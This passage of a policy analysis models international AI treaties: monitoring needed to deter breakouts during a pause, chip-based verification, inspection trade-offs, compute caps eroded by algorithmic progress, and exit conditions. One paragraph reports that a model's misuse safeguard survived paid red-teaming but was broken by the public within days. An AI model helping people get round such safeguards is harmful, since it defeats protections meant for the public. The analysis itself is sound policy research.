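To find out whether the countries would comply, Gan uses a separate game with milder risks. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

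| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond (*T*) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (*R*) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring can help because the victim of a breakout gets 1.0 if it restarts its own program and only 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its rival should believe the threat to restart.

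### The least monitoring that deters and the most the parties will buy

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would expose a cheater. The probability that a cheater escapes detection over a response window of *w* months is exp(−*mw*). The condition for compliance requires this probability to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the follower, so monitoring must be able to expose a cheater at least 0.032 times a month on average, or about once every 31 months.

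Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, while cooperating instead of racing gains each of them 1.5, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The minimum rate needed to prevent cheating equals this maximum when the response window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than cooperation gains, so the countries would rather race.

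At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The would-be cheater holds back only because failure would subtract 1.5 from its payoff, while success would add 0.7. A government that underestimated how much its rival wanted to win could easily lose everything it had hoped to protect. Most governments would probably want a lower chance of a successful breakout, but in this example the monitoring would cost too much. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

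Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by advancing too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 only if it discovers the breakout in time, and 0.6 otherwise. In the model, two countries could therefore sustain a pause, but they might race instead.

### Why time runs out during the pause

The countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that their research capacity, which grows more slowly because of diminishing returns, doubles every year. The follower stays the same distance behind, but a secret program that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though neither side has broken any rule, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout becomes more expensive.

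| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum findings per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 18 the countries barely prefer the agreement. The window shrinks to its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring. An inspection standard that works at first can also fail later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout are in time at the start of the pause but too late at month 12.

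This problem arises because the cap freezes capabilities but lets compute keep growing. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the follower's compute did not grow at all, Gan's equations imply that the window would stay the same length throughout the pause. A treaty that limited chips as well as capabilities would therefore give its parties more time.

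### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

Gan varies the assumptions to see how long cooperation could last:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs one month to restart its program | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
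| The follower's time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader would have 55% of strategic control | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The leader's window is still longer than that at month 31.8. The game stops applying then because the 36-month pause has only 4.2 months left, too little time for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

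Equal safety research helps without changing the response window. In the simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe after a full pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

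Agreements are harder to sustain between more closely matched rivals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but they would at half the price. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which would also be shorter than the critical window.

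If the two sides are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. No agreement can start if a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months' worth.

With a big lead, however, the follower may have less to lose by cheating. In Gan's model, if the leader has 55% of strategic control both during the pause and in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends sooner. Roussel and colleagues find a stronger version of this effect in their "Subversion" case, where the follower races even though the leader pauses. Gan does not connect the size of the lead to the division of control, so we can't tell from the model which effect of a big lead would be larger.

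A more dangerous technology can also make cheating harder to deter. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the simulations, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that discovered a breakout would then rather wait than join the race, so its rival could cheat without fearing a response, as in the game of Chicken, and no amount of monitoring would help. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the threat of joining it deters cheating, but by month 10.4 there is too little time to respond. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat deters cheating from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

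These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A includes a five-year pause, longer than any of these agreements lasts. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder, and repeated renewals, which might make it easier.

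The most important assumption may be that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause passes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader still reaches the final stage first, even after waiting the full 36 months. The breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for military gain. The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates, because it appears in every variation that gives the parties some time to respond.

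### How much the first defector gains

Gan assumes that a cheater caught in time faces the same contest as if it had never cheated, but in practice it would probably keep some of its head start. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie compare agreements by the size of that head start. The guarantees would be security processors built into AI chips, which could prove to other countries how the chips were being used or block certain uses.

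In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side breaks it, a race follows, and with probability *P* the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins, which is worth *U* to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the first side to defect wins with probability *h*, it does better by complying when

*U*(1 − *P*)*h* < 1.

If *U* is 1.5 and *P* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. With no head start, that chance would be about 50%, so a cheater could gain a substantial advantage and still not find it worth the risk.

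This result is very sensitive to *U*. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, and if it is worth more than about 2.2, cheating pays even without a head start. Aarne and Petrie estimate that *U* would be between 2 and 10 for states that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They settle on 1.5 as a compromise between such states and ones that mostly want to keep what they have. A greater risk of catastrophe can compensate. With *U* at 2 and *P* at 33%, the limit is back to about 75%. By the inequality, no head start is enough to tempt a party once *P* is above 1 − 1/*U*. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*U*, which is correct only when *U* is 2.)

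Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two ways of using the chips. Under a verification agreement, the chips provide evidence of the computations they have run, but their owners can still break the rules. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and the parties can change the rules only by signing an update together.

A ruleset enforced by chips could give a successful cheater a larger head start than a verification agreement would, even though the ruleset seems stronger. If one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would still enforce them, and the rival might need a long time to remove the restrictions. Under a verification agreement, the rival could abandon the limits as soon as it discovered the breach, which would keep the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification agreements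 to be more stable in most circumstances.

They would prefer a ruleset if a breach of only a few hours could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage, since nobody could respond in time. They consider this implausible at present. A verification agreement could also collapse suddenly, because every party would own many unrestricted chips that it could switch to forbidden work. The danger of collapse gives each party more reason not to cheat, but it would make any breach that did occur more harmful.

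The same inequality applies to joining an agreement, with *h* as a country's chance of winning if it stays out. Assuming *U* is 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance would join only if *P* were above 17%. A follower could make joining more attractive by offering the leader concessions.

Aarne and Petrie's model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than they calculate. They also assume that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a violation. In practice, the evidence might be ambiguous, such as a refused inspection. A party caught in a small violation could try to restore trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, but parties that discovered one secret data center would wonder how many more there were.

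### When violations become smaller

Gan keeps the price of monitoring constant during the pause, but it could easily rise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of a hardware-based agreement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips already monitored, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a violation, finding undeclared chips becomes unworkable first, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. The eight proposals the paper reviews focus more on chips that are already under control.

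In Gan's example, cooperation would end at month 12 instead of month 18.9 if monitoring became 25% more expensive over the first year.

Tracking new chips from the factory could offset this. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be feasible for now because only a few companies make the necessary parts and equipment. If it worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A cheater would also be limited to the chips it had hidden by then, whereas Gan's follower can use a growing national program. Good tracking might therefore make monitoring cheaper and keep the response window from shrinking as quickly.

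### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that in arms control these resources are usually negligible compared with the costs of an arms race or a war. They argue that agreements fail instead because inspections that prove a state's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses.

In their model, one state decides in each period whether to arm in secret, and the other monitors it. An agreement must first meet a transparency requirement, meaning that inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 5 more to the first state than losing it, and having new weapons is worth 20 more than being punished. A secret attempt costs 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success in each period.

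The attempt then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 − 0.5, or 1.5. To cancel that gain, the chance of losing the 5 must be at least 30%. The state loses the 5 whenever it succeeds, because its rival then sees the new weapons, so inspectors have to catch 22% of the attempts that fail. If the chance of success were 20%, they would have to catch 63%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the slight discounting between periods. Faster progress in a technology therefore calls for more intrusive inspections.

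Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no side effects, the two states could always reach an agreement, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The state that might arm could open itself to inspection until its rival would almost certainly notice any attempt to arm. The rival would then be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, a short response window can rule out an agreement because monitoring is expensive.

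An agreement also has to keep the inspected state secure. The monitoring state must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. When proving compliance requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one.

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. To prove compliance, Iraq would have had to give inspectors access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. If a party to an AI treaty turned inspectors away, it might be cheating or protecting an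 unrelated secret.

The conflict between the two requirements is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and when its makers keep other secrets at the same sites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. AI chips are an extreme case because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Private companies own many of the data centers, which should make inspections less sensitive than visits to military bases, but a data center may also run military work, and the models inside it are valuable secrets.

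Leaks would add to the problem Gan describes. When Gan halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the follower takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspections that taught the follower how the leader's models worked would shorten the catch-up time, so inspecting too intensively for cheating could leave less time to respond to it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the conflict. Better satellites and other sensors let a state check on its rival without entering its territory. States with open societies are easier to monitor from outside. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a party was complying, if both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies. Inspectors can also use instruments that reveal only one fact, such as whether a missile leaving a factory is banned.

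Domestic politics may also affect how much monitoring states choose. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception choose intensive verification.

The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would work like the missile instruments, since an owner could prove particular facts about a computation without revealing the rest. Each country would first have to be sure that the security processors contained no hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals design the processors together, or that every chip carry two, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs disagree.

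## Why parties press to raise or reinterpret a limit they signed

Inspections cannot stop parties from openly loosening a limit, and a party that wins a higher cap or a new exception does not need to cheat. Treaty members can therefore build an excellent compliance record by keeping the limits loose.

### What a good compliance record shows

In the early 1990s several scholars found that states usually obey treaties, even ones with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states avoid signing treaties they expect to break. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes, because it has switched to easier music. It measures a treaty's "depth" by how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

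Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to prevent cheating. Even the threat of an endless trade war could sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

Downs and colleagues consider most Cold War arms control shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%, which was close to what both sides had already planned. Later treaties made real cuts with no new penalties, which seems to count against their argument. But those cuts came as the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons the two sides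 would have kept without a treaty.

A fixed cap on training compute would restrict developers more each year. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth would have continued without a treaty, a cap set at the size of today's largest training run would, after three years, limit developers to 1/125 of the compute they would otherwise have used. Full compliance in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that developers would comply in the third. As the cap became harder to enforce, the parties could strengthen the penalties or raise the cap, and raising it would be easier.

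### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that such rivals also have more reason to hold out for better terms. In the model, two states first choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Until one gives way, both are worse off for having no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose.

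Suppose the worse deal is worth 5 a year more to a state than no agreement, and the better deal is worth 6 more. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, they may take a year on average to agree. At 2%, the same formula gives an average of five years. A state that expects to collect the extra 1 a year for decades has reason to wait longer for it. This result assumes that only two deals are possible. States that can offer compromises may settle sooner, although Fearon notes that long standoffs remain possible when neither knows how much the other would accept.

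Fearon sees the early Cold War partly as a contest of this kind. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. In Fearon's reading, Dulles expected a better deal later and was willing to pay for an arms race in the meantime. Inspection problems also discouraged agreement in those years, so the case does not show the effect of bargaining alone.

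If one state's power grows after the states sign, it can threaten to return to open competition unless the others give it better terms. In Fearon's model, the more powerful state is the one that would lose less if cooperation ended.

Unequal deals are also harder to enforce. Suppose cooperation produces benefits of 1 a year for two states to divide, each loses 1 a year under open competition, and a cheater gets 2 a year until its rival responds. By Fearon's formula, if one state receives only a tenth of the benefits, its rival has to detect and respond to cheating about a third sooner than under an even split.

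### What each side would want changed

A treaty that froze AI capabilities at once would preserve the leader's advantage while it lasted. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The follower would get the worse deal, so it would have more reason than the leader to cheat or demand new terms. Its bargaining position would also improve if it kept adding chips, as in Gan's model of a pause, because it could catch up faster if the treaty ended. It might ask to advance to the leader's level, or for access to the leader's models.

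The positions reverse if the parties set the cap above what either has reached. The leader reaches the cap first and has to stop while the follower catches up, so the leader then has more reason to want a higher cap. Even under an immediate freeze, a leader might prefer to resume development before the follower has so many chips that the leader would have too little time to respond to a breakout.

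Companies at the cap could no longer win customers by training more capable models, but they could argue about what the rules cover. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. If a treaty counted only the final training run, a company that already owned a powerful model could produce a nearly equal one for about a thirtieth of the compute. The company would favor that interpretation, while a worried rival would want to count the older model's training too. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when customers run it, which a cap on training would not limit unless its drafters included it.

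States outside the treaty could keep developing AI while its members held back, and they might demand generous terms for joining. Their progress would also give members a reason to loosen the limits. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows members to leave a treaty after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if an outside state bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and began to build the data center. Some agreements provide in advance for a response to outsiders, like the "escalator" clause of the interwar naval treaties and the clauses in some AI companies' safety policies that refer to what rivals do.

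### Escape clauses

Trade agreements relieve pressure from companies through escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models a government that cannot predict how strongly domestic firms will demand protection from imports. In each period, the government can comply, break the agreement for good, or use the escape clause, which means accepting a penalty and returning to compliance later.

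The size of the penalty matters most. In an illustrative case, the gain from ignoring a limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 each year, and the government would lose 9 if the treaty ended permanently.

| Penalty for using the escape clause | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Suspends the limit in 80% of years and never leaves |
| 8 | Suspends the limit in 20% of years and never leaves |
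| Above 9 | Never uses the clause, and has a 10% chance each year of leaving for good |

With a penalty above 9, the treaty has less than a 50% chance of lasting seven years. A moderate penalty keeps the government in the treaty, but the limit does not apply in the years when the pressure is greatest.

Trade history fits this pattern. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Countries invoked it about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping clause, which had no such requirement, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The two clauses have different legal tests, so the compensation requirement may not explain the whole difference.

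Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make treaties easier to agree on, because a bad bargain would not bind a party in every circumstance. That would lead parties to bargain less hard than they do in Fearon's model.

The major nuclear treaties had no temporary escape clauses, though some let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the military is the main interested group and often takes part in the talks. An AI treaty would be more like a trade agreement in this respect, because it would restrict companies with customers, investors and lobbyists.

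An escape clause would work differently for AI, however. A country that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again, but a company that trained a model above the cap during a suspension would still have the model afterward and know how to build another. A short suspension could therefore give the company a permanent lead. Escape clauses would suit a limit on training less well than obligations that a party can easily resume, such as a limit on how widely companies deploy a model.

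### How much a fixed compute cap permits after three years

Better algorithms loosen a compute cap even if no party asks to raise it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 216 (6³) times as much compute today, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

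To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. A single H100 chip could reach the third-year cap in 54 days, compared with 32 years for the original cap. Inspectors would then have to look for individual machines rather than large data centers.

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. Without it, compute would grow fivefold and efficiency sixfold each year, equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute. With the cap, only the efficiency gain would remain. In the statistical model behind the sixfold estimate, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so AI would keep improving at slightly more than half its former pace.

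The rate of improvement is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher and colleagues use three times a year. The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | Cap that would hold capability still | Time for one H100 to reach that cap |
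|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI, low) | 8× | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² | 14 months |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 216× | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 54 days |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 1,000× | 10²¹ | 12 days |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high) | 125,000× | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The estimate measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached.

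All of these rates come from a period when compute was growing, and a cap might reduce them. Some inventions help more in larger training runs. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The benefit of such an invention keeps increasing as training runs grow, but a developer at the cap gets only the benefit for that scale and then has to invent something new.

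In the experiments, inventions that help equally at every scale account for an efficiency gain of only about 2.6 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) spreads that gain over 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. If nothing else improved under a cap, efficiency would rise only about 30% in three years. That estimate is probably much too low, because researchers would keep looking for inventions that work well at the permitted scale. The experiments also leave out better training data, which, according to Epoch AI's essay, is probably why models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

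At any of the higher rates, the parties would have to cut the cap deeply just to keep the treaty as strict as when they signed it. Each cut would ban training runs that had been legal the year before. Companies would see a new restriction, even though the permitted capability had not changed, and would lobby against it. A party that wanted a looser treaty would only have to block the next cut.

### When the parties should raise the cap

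Finke searched eight agreements or families of agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer for rules on when to relax or end their limits. None includes a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke proposes four properties for a good condition. It should be accurate, meaning that the parties meet it only when the danger has fallen. The parties should be able to verify that they have met it. It should leave each state enough control over its own policy that the state is willing to stay. Preferably, it should also have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

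Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. For example, everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Finke assigned the grades below.

| Condition for raising the cap or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies prepare to race and lobby before the date |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | A party claims that an ordinary event justifies withdrawal |
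| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the cap causes an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state that has to take part refuses |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Companies meet the wording without reducing the danger |

Vague conditions for raising a limit invite pressure because each side can claim the evidence supports its position. If a treaty allowed a higher cap once AI was "adequately safe", companies could fund favorable studies and governments could choose sympathetic experts. A precise test can also fail. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, none of whom got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test,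 the parties would have raised the cap too early.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data center has been built.

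Requiring the parties to approve the conditions would protect a cautious government from lax ones and an impatient government from impossible ones. But if the treaty expires unless everyone votes to extend it, a party that wants no limits can reject every proposal and wait. If the treaty continues unless everyone votes to relax it, a party that benefits from the freeze can do the same. Finke mentions that a subset of the members could decide instead, though a great power that lost the vote might still withdraw.

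### Whether more fear would remove the pressure

Governments that are more afraid of AI would presumably choose a lower cap, but each could still want to exceed it. Suppose, for example, that two countries choose capability levels *x* and *y*. The first gains *x* from its own systems, plus *x* − *y* from being ahead. Each bears a danger of *f*(*x*² + *y*²)/2, where *f* measures how dangerous they think AI is.

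The best common cap for the two countries is 1/(2*f*). If one complies with it, the other would do best by advancing to 2/*f*.

| Danger (*f*) | Best common cap | Best level for a cheater | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.6 |

Doubling the danger halves the cap, but a country that cheats would still want to go to four times the permitted level. However large *f* is, a country that takes a small first step beyond the cap gains about 1.5 times the size of that step, because it gets the whole advantage while its rival bears half of the added danger.

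Fear still helps because it halves the gain from cheating, so an expected penalty worth 8 would deter the more worried country but not the other. Danger may also rise suddenly instead of smoothly. If both governments believed that any system above a certain level would probably kill everyone, neither would want to cross that level, even in secret. Governments also sometimes keep commitments they would gain from breaking, because they care about their reputation or because officials think they should. These replies are more convincing for a large breakout than for a slight violation, which adds little danger and is easy for an official to excuse.

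Two governments may also disagree about the danger. In the example, a country that sets *f* at 0.1 prefers a common cap of 5, while one that sets it at 0.2 prefers 2.5. Any level in between is a possible compromise, and an election or a reassuring scientific result could reopen the question. The less worried country would then have both an honest and a competitive reason to ask for a higher cap.

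### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, became stricter over time. It first required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

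Article 2 of the protocol made these changes easier by letting the parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. They have to seek consensus first, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote. Since the 1990 reforms, that vote has also needed majorities among both developing and industrial countries. An adjustment normally binds every party after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A government that dislikes an adjustment can leave the protocol, but Finke found that none has.

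The protocol may have been easy to obey at first. Downs and colleagues cite studies concluding that its original cuts were close to what countries would have made anyway. Later cuts became easier as chemical companies developed substitutes, and the companies that sold them gained from a ban on the older products. Few AI companies would gain from a lower compute cap, and better algorithms would make exceeding the cap more rewarding each year.

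The adjustment procedure would also give less protection in a treaty dominated by the United States and China, because either could threaten to leave if the other members outvoted it. The two countries might do better to agree at the start that the compute cap would fall on a fixed schedule unless both voted to stop the cuts. A country that wanted looser limits would then have to persuade its rival, because it could not block the next cut alone.

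## Experiments, war games and simulations of racing and restraint

Nobody knows exactly what level of capability would make AI catastrophic, so a treaty would have to set its cap below a range of guesses. Climate economists have studied how people behave in a similar position by giving groups money and letting them spend some of it to avoid a shared disaster.

### Known and uncertain danger levels

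In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. The students announced non-binding targets and pledges, saw everyone else's, and then bought their chips at the same time.

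Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. For the other 20 groups, a computer picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the loss. They had set higher targets than the first groups, about 167 chips on average, but bought only about 79.

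The difference comes from what one more chip is worth. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also earns €0.05, so spending €1 returns €0.20. The ten members together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200.

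An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. In a range *w* chips wide, it reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/*w*. Self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if this saving is at least €0.95, which means that *w* can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of that line, with ten groups for each:

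| Threshold | Expected saving from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 figures, so the two papers probably share those 20 groups. Cooperation falls between the second and third rows, as the theory predicts.

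The same reasoning applies to a state considering a small step past a cap. If the danger could begin anywhere in a wide range, the step adds little to the chance of catastrophe, and the state keeps the whole advantage. If the parties set the cap below that range, a small breach adds no danger. Fear of catastrophe would then do little to deter breaches, and the parties would have to rely on inspections and penalties.

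Uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered much less. In half of the 2012 groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and this made no significant difference. Governments might therefore not need to agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as each thought it bad enough to justify restraint.

Experiments in which students risk €15 are weak evidence of how governments would behave. A much worse catastrophe would let players cooperate over a wider range, because the range they can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. But the students gained nothing by outdoing one another, whereas a state that exceeds the cap may gain a military or economic lead.

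### Repeated play and late warnings

Unlike the German students, who chose only once, treaty parties would watch each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play for ten rounds in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common fund. After each round, everyone saw what the others had paid. If the fund ended below the threshold, the players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

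| What the group knew about the threshold | Average paid into the fund |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 |
| $0 to $240 | $101 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 |

Only the more precise warning raised payments significantly. This suggests that research on where AI becomes dangerous might help maintain a treaty's cap on capabilities, but only if it locates that point fairly precisely.

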